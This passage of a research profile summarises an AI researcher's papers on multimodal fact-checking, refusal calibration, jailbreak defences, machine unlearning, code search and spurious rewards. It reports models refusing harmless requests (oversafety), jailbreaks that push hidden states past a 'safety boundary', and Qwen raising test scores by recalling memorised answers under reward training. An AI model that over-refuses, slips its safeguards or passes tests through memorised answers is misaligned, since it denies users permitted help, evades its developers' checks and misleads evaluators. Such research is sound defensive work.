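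Geng had a leading role in the work on images. In *Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Real-World Fact-Checking*, Geng, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) tested how well VLMs could judge claims about pictures without searching for evidence. GPT-4V was right on 80% to 84% of claims in three public datasets. A model may have seen published fact-checks during training, so the team also collected 186 claims from articles that appeared after GPT-4V's release. GPT-4V was right on 73.7% of these. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA was right on 55.9%, slightly less than if it had called every claim false.

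Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, built a much larger dataset from the work of 22 fact-checking organisations in 17 countries. It has 4,982 images and 6,980 claims in ten languages. Geng and Jonathan Tonglet are equal first authors. The six tasks follow a fact-checker's work:

- extract the claim from a screenshot of a post
- work out why someone posted it
- detect fake or altered images
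- find an image's original context, such as its date and place
- check a suspected location against maps and satellite photographs
- decide whether the claim is true

The original context matters most. Given an English claim and its image, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.9 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding the true context raised the score to 88.9, but adding context the model had worked out itself raised it only to 73.7. The location task, with 195 examples in all and 72 for testing, is too small to support firm conclusions.

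### Safety calibration

*VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of calibration to refusals. Safety calibration is how well a model refuses or warns about unsafe requests while answering safe ones. A vision-language model can fail by helping with a dangerous request (undersafety) or by refusing a harmless one (oversafety), and safety research had concentrated on undersafety. The paper has ten authors, with Geng and Qing Li as equal first authors.

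The benchmark has 3,600 image-text pairs. In the image-centric half, the same question is paired with a safe picture and a similar-looking unsafe one, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms, so the model has to recognise the danger from the picture. In the text-centric half, the model has to judge the danger from the wording. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about a computer program that resembles a question about killing a person.

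The team reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of request:

$$SRA_s = \frac{\text{safe requests answered without refusal or warning}}{\text{all safe requests}}$$

$$SRA_u = \frac{\text{unsafe requests refused or flagged}}{\text{all unsafe requests}}$$

Unlike ECE, these measures do not use confidence scores. A model can score equally on both and still perform poorly, since one that refused half of all requests at random would score 50% on each. $SRA_s$ also does not measure whether the answer to a safe question is correct.

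The team tested eleven VLMs, with GPT-4o judging the responses, including its own. These are the averages for four of them on the image-centric half:

| Model | Safe requests handled correctly (%) | Unsafe requests handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.7 | 89.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 91.6 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 95.0 | 31.3 |

Claude was too cautious, GPT-4o was too permissive, and LLaVA failed to refuse more than two thirds of the unsafe requests. Geng and colleagues ranked Claude first overall, with 78.4% against 75.6% for GPT-4o. But because the dataset is half safe and half unsafe, GPT-4o's overall score should be the average of its two scores, 77.6%, which nearly matches Claude's. Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems.

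Geng and colleagues then tried four fixes that don't require retraining the model. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to assess safety before answering, had mixed results. Showing it one or two worked examples helped more. With one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on unsafe requests in the pornography category rose from 6.3% to 71.2%, while accuracy on safe ones fell by only 2.7 points. The fourth fix, from an earlier paper by Li, Geng and others, shifts the model's hidden states in a safer direction as it generates an answer.

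The more effective fixes made the models less useful. The team measured usefulness on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, and ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and fix | POPE accuracy (%) | ScienceQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 85.3 → 80.4 | 82.5 → 78.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one example | 84.5 → 82.6 | 77.5 → 74.5 |
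| LLaVA-1.6 (7B), shifted hidden states | 86.3 → 82.5 | 74.9 → 73.2 |

A loss of 2 to 5 points on ordinary questions is a high price if most users never make an unsafe request.

### Defending against jailbreaks

VSCBench mostly tests direct questions, but some users try to get around a model's refusals with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks. Geng was first author of a 2025 paper that found weaknesses in the safety mechanisms of multimodal models and in existing defences. He was also second of five authors on *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which describes Activation Boundary Defense, a defence for text-only models.

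Earlier studies disagreed about which layers of a model are affected by jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues argue that those studies used too few prompts, often around 100. They ran more than 30,000 prompts through Vicuna-7B and compared the hidden states at the last token. The hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused formed a cluster, and those of successful jailbreaks mostly fell outside it, especially in the low and middle layers. The team calls the edge of the cluster the safety boundary and, in their account, the model no longer recognises a request as harmful once its hidden state is outside that boundary.

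The defence pulls stray hidden states back. It replaces each number $x$ in a hidden state with

$$x' = \alpha \tanh(\beta(x - \mu)) + \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average for that layer. The function $\tanh$ is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If $\alpha\beta$ is close to 1, numbers near the average therefore hardly change, while extreme ones end up no further than $\alpha$ from it. An automated search chooses the layers and the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that block the most attacks while changing the fewest layers. It mostly chose low and middle layers, such as the 5th and 12th in Vicuna-7B.

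According to the abstract, the defence blocks over 98% of attacks on average and reduces general ability by less than 2%. The detailed results are less even. The table shows average results across four attacks, each tried on 50 harmful requests. It also shows the quality and speed of Vicuna-7B's answers to ordinary questions. SafeDecoding and Intention Analysis are earlier defences.

| Defence | Blocked, Llama-2 (%) | Blocked, Vicuna-7B (%) | Answer quality (1 to 5) | Seconds per query |
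|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.5 | 3.28 | 2.29 |
| Activation Boundary Defense | 98.0 | 69.5 | 3.33 | 2.30 |
| SafeDecoding | 98.0 | 92.5 | 3.25 | 2.24 |
| Intention Analysis | 100 | 100 | 2.69 | 4.28 |

On Llama-2, which has had safety training, the new defence works about as well as the best alternatives. On Vicuna-7B, it preserves the quality of answers, which Intention Analysis does not. SafeDecoding blocks far more attacks on Vicuna-7B than the new defence does, with almost no loss of quality, but it needs an additional tuned model.

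The team had tuned the defence against a single attack. On Vicuna-7B, it stopped every prompt from a closely related attack, but only 44% to 76% of prompts from the other three. Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to Vicuna-7B's lack of dedicated safety training, which leaves its boundary unclear. The defence strengthens a model's existing ability to recognise harmful requests, so it helps less when that ability is weak. The team did not test attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

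## Unlearning, code search and the move to Linköping University, 2025 to 2026

### Removing knowledge from language models

Jailbreak defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep users from reaching it. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. A developer might use it to delete personal data on request or to remove copyrighted text. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would also work, but it takes far too much computation to repeat for every request.

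Geng worked on a review of the methods while at MBZUAI. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \{-\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_f$ its error on the data to forget, $\mathcal{L}_r$ its error on the data to keep, and $\lambda$ the importance of keeping. The current version lists Qing Li first and Geng second; an earlier one had them the other way round.

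The survey divides the methods into four families:

- Direct fine-tuning trains the model on the data to forget. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, which forgets thoroughly but often ruins the model's writing.
- Localised methods concentrate the changes on particular layers or neurons, in some cases after working out which ones hold the knowledge.
- Auxiliary methods train a helper model on the unwanted data and use it to correct the original.
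- Input and output methods leave the weights alone and rely on prompts or filters. They are cheap and do little harm, but the knowledge is easy to recover.

Li and colleagues give methods that first locate the knowledge to be removed their highest ratings for both forgetting it and retaining the rest, though these methods need more computation. The ratings are a rough guide because they are only "low", "medium" or "high".

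### SAUCE

Fine-tuning a VLM to forget fish can make it refuse to describe any picture that contains one. In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) aimed to make the model forget fish but still describe the person holding one. Geng is second of six authors on the paper, which also dates from his time at MBZUAI and appeared at ICCV, a computer vision conference.

A VLM has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language model that writes from them. The team attached a sparse autoencoder to the encoder's second-to-last layer. This small network rewrites a vector $x$ as a much longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x}$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1,024 numbers become 65,536 features. The team trained it on about 1.28 million photographs to minimise

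$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Many features then each respond to one recognisable thing, such as trains or violins.

To find the features for a concept, the team compared pictures that contain it, $D_c$, with pictures that don't, $D_n$. If $\mu_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on a set of pictures, its score is

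$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_n)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_n)}$$

When the VLM runs, SAUCE multiplies the highest-scoring features by −0.5, rebuilds the vector and passes it on. The VLM's weights stay the same.

The team tested 60 concepts on two vision-language models. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when asked to describe pictures. Preference optimisation, usually the strongest competing method here, trains the model to prefer a refusal over the original answer.

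| Method | Objects and sports: target forgotten (%) | Objects and sports: similar concepts kept (%) | Colours, emotions and materials: target forgotten (%) | Colours, emotions and materials: similar concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 59.1 | 53.6 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Preference optimisation | 74.6 | 84.7 | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| SAUCE | 86.3 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

SAUCE beat the next-best method at forgetting by an average of 18 percentage points across both models. Its lead was 12 to 16 points for objects and sports and 22 to 24 points for the more abstract concepts.

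The model can hallucinate a replacement for a concept it has unlearned. With "bird" removed, LLaVA described a bird on a branch as a large red and black cat, and with "wooden" removed, it described a wooden boat as plastic. The forgetting score still counts these outputs as successes because the target is gone.

Whether this counts as unlearning is also debatable. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that only suppress its effects. SAUCE is a suppression method, since anyone who runs the model without the autoencoder gets the concept back. It does resist indirect attacks fairly well. When the team asked questions in Chinese or compressed the model, SAUCE's forgetting score on yes-or-no questions fell by about 5%, compared with more than 10% for the two strongest competing methods.

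The practical advantage is that the autoencoder can be reused for any number of concepts once it is trained, which took 54 hours on one high-end processor. It also worked on a larger LLaVA with the same vision encoder, but it badly damaged the general abilities of LLaVA-1.6, which takes in more detailed images.

### Protecting neighbouring concepts

Making a model unlearn one person can make it worse at recognising others. In *SGPVT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this proximal collateral damage. Geng is the third of seven authors and lists a Linköping affiliation. The project came mainly from Southeast University, where he took his bachelor's degree.

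When the SGPVT team made LLaVA forget Joe Biden, the model lost more accuracy on concepts whose pictures resembled Biden's. *AUVIC* (2025) had already reported this pattern for eight concepts, although the SGPVT abstract presents its work as the first systematic analysis of the problem. In one of the *AUVIC* tests, making a model forget one public figure cut its recognition of Biden to 11% but left its recognition of Taylor Swift largely unaffected. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same effect in text models, which the SGPVT team had left for future work.

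The obvious remedy is to collect pictures of every related concept and train the model to keep them, which takes a lot of work. SGPVT makes artificial neighbours. It takes the vectors for the parts of a picture that matter most to the target's name, and rotates each one in a random direction. If $\hat{v}$ is the original vector scaled to length 1 and $\hat{n}$ is a random direction at right angles to it, the new vector is

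$$\tilde{v} = \hat{v}\cos\theta + \hat{n}\sin\theta, \qquad \theta = \arccos(s)$$

This gives the two vectors a cosine similarity of exactly $s$. During training, $s$ varies between nearly 1 (almost identical to the target) and the typical similarity of unrelated pictures. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the target's name on the real pictures, while a second objective keeps the model's output on the rotated vectors close to that of an unmodified copy of the model.

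The team tested three VLMs on up to six concepts each. These are some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as accuracy on related concepts:

| Concept removed | Before unlearning (%) | Best rival (%) | SGPVT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 93.1 | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Taylor Swift | 97.8 | 61.4 | 63.2 |
| Joe Biden | 98.5 | 73.0 | 75.5 |
| Harry Potter | 97.9 | 27.2 | 34.5 |

SGPVT kept the most in all fifteen comparisons, but its average lead over the next-best method was only about 2 points. The remaining damage was often severe, as with Trump. Training length mattered far more than the choice of method. In a separate test of SGPVT, accuracy on related concepts was 98.5% after 5 training steps, when the model had forgotten little, and 0.5% after 30 steps.

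Geng also lists a 2026 journal article on the same problem in image generators, *Forgotten Horizons in Concept Erasure*.

### The post at Linköping

Geng works in Linköping's division for Artificial Intelligence and Integrated Computer Systems (AIICS). He belongs to its Reasoning and Learning Lab, led by Fredrik Heintz, which works on trustworthy AI, software agents, robots and drones. His profiles give no start date. The code search paper described below lists him at both Linköping and MBZUAI, but it came out as a preprint in June 2025 and at ACL in July 2026, so it gives only a rough date for the move.

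Geng lists LLM safety, AI agents for software engineering, and embodied tasks, in which AI acts in the physical world, as his current focus on his university profile. He is particularly interested in robot learning, though none of the 2026 papers on his Linköping profiles is about robots. His broader aim, according to his homepage, is to build "reliable and transparent AI systems" that can work safely with people. He is also an area chair for ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main language technology conferences.

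Geng takes no position on AI governance or long-term risk on his profile pages. In the unlearning survey, Li and colleagues write that both the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the EU's AI Act mandate a "right to be forgotten". The GDPR does include that right, but the AI Act contains no equivalent.

### Searching for good code

Programmers and coding models often search for existing code to reuse. A search system usually converts the request and each piece of code into vectors and ranks the code by similarity, so a buggy program can rank as high as a working one. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search systems rank the better version higher. Geng and Fengyu Cai of Darmstadt are equal first authors.

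The benchmark has 42,725 queries and 134,907 pieces of code in 11 programming languages. It pairs good and bad code written for the same purpose, where quality means correctness, speed, security or use of up-to-date library functions. In one pair, both programs create encryption keys, but one makes 1,024-bit keys, which are no longer secure. More than 60% of the queries are about outdated functions in Python, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

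The main measure is the share of good–bad pairs in which the good code gets the higher score:

$$\text{PPA} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{n \in N} \mathbb{1}\,[s(p) > s(n)]$$

$P$ and $N$ are the good and bad programs for a query, and $s$ is the search system's score. Random ranking gives 50%. The table shows four of the 23 systems on one dataset for each kind of quality.

| System | Correct over faulty (%) | Fast over slow (%) | Secure over insecure (%) | Current over outdated (%) |
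|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 46.1 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 17.7 |
| E5-large | 46.2 | 46.7 | 54.1 | 46.8 |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 52.2 | 47.8 | 47.6 | 53.4 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 59.6 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 57.3 |

Voyage-code-3, a commercial system for code, was the only one to beat random ranking on every dataset. It scored 68% to 70% on the three datasets not shown. For two of those, GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries by summarising the corrected code, which may have made the corrected version easier to match. Asking instruction-following systems for high-quality code, or even low-quality code, made almost no difference.

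The preprint's results seem to include a copying error, because two pairs of unrelated systems have identical quality scores on six of the seven datasets. The other systems show the same weakness, so the main conclusion still holds.

Geng and colleagues then trained two open search models on pairs of good and bad code. The models' preference for good code rose by 20% to 30%, with little change in how well they found relevant code. The gain on outdated functions is less impressive than it looks, because the training examples and the test drew on the same collection of function replacements. Three code-writing models also produced fewer security flaws when given results from the retrained search models. All three code-writing models were small and already old, so the benefit for current coding agents is unknown.

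According to the Reasoning and Learning Lab's *News & Publications*, the paper received a Senior Area Chair Highlight at ACL 2026, a distinction given to fewer than 1% of accepted papers. A follow-up, CodeMMR, extends code search to images and was presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

### Rewards for wrong answers

Developers often improve a model's mathematical ability with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In 2025, other researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. A second group suspected that the model's training data had included the test questions and that the model was reproducing memorized answers.

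In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside the model. Geng is the fifth of eight authors and is listed with a Linköping address. Like CoQuIR, the paper received funding from TrustLLM, an EU project to build an open model for European languages, which Linköping coordinates.

The team measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500, a widely used test, but rose on the full text of question and answer. Both rose for Meta's LLaMA, which showed no sign of having memorised the test. This suggests that training strengthened Qwen's recall of particular answers while making it a worse language model overall.

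To find where the recall happens, the team copied internal signals from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, and checked whether the right answers appeared. They also tracked the hidden states across layers with neural differential equations, citing HD-NDEs. The paths for memorised and other questions diverged most strongly at layers 18 to 20.

The team then restored part of each of those three layers to its state before training. Accuracy on the apparently memorised questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on another test, MinervaMath. The original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions, which is surprisingly high given that the team treated questions as memorised if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

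The most direct evidence comes from an automatic switch that halves the activity of 50 neurons when a probe of the hidden state at layer 19 detects likely memorisation.

| Test | Questions that triggered the switch | Accuracy without switch (%) | Accuracy with switch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, questions newly correct after training | 79 of 128 | 100.0 | 85.2 |
| AIME-2025 | 0 of 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
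| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

The switch removed 19 of the 128 new successes and left the results on newer tests almost unchanged. This is good evidence that some of the improvement was recall. It doesn't show that all of it was, because the other 109 successes remained. They may have remained because the memory is spread over more of the network than the switch reaches.

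A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model showed the same pattern, and Yan and colleagues limit their claim about the mechanism to the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen3-8B also showed signs of having memorised test questions, while LLaMA and OLMo, another open model, did not.
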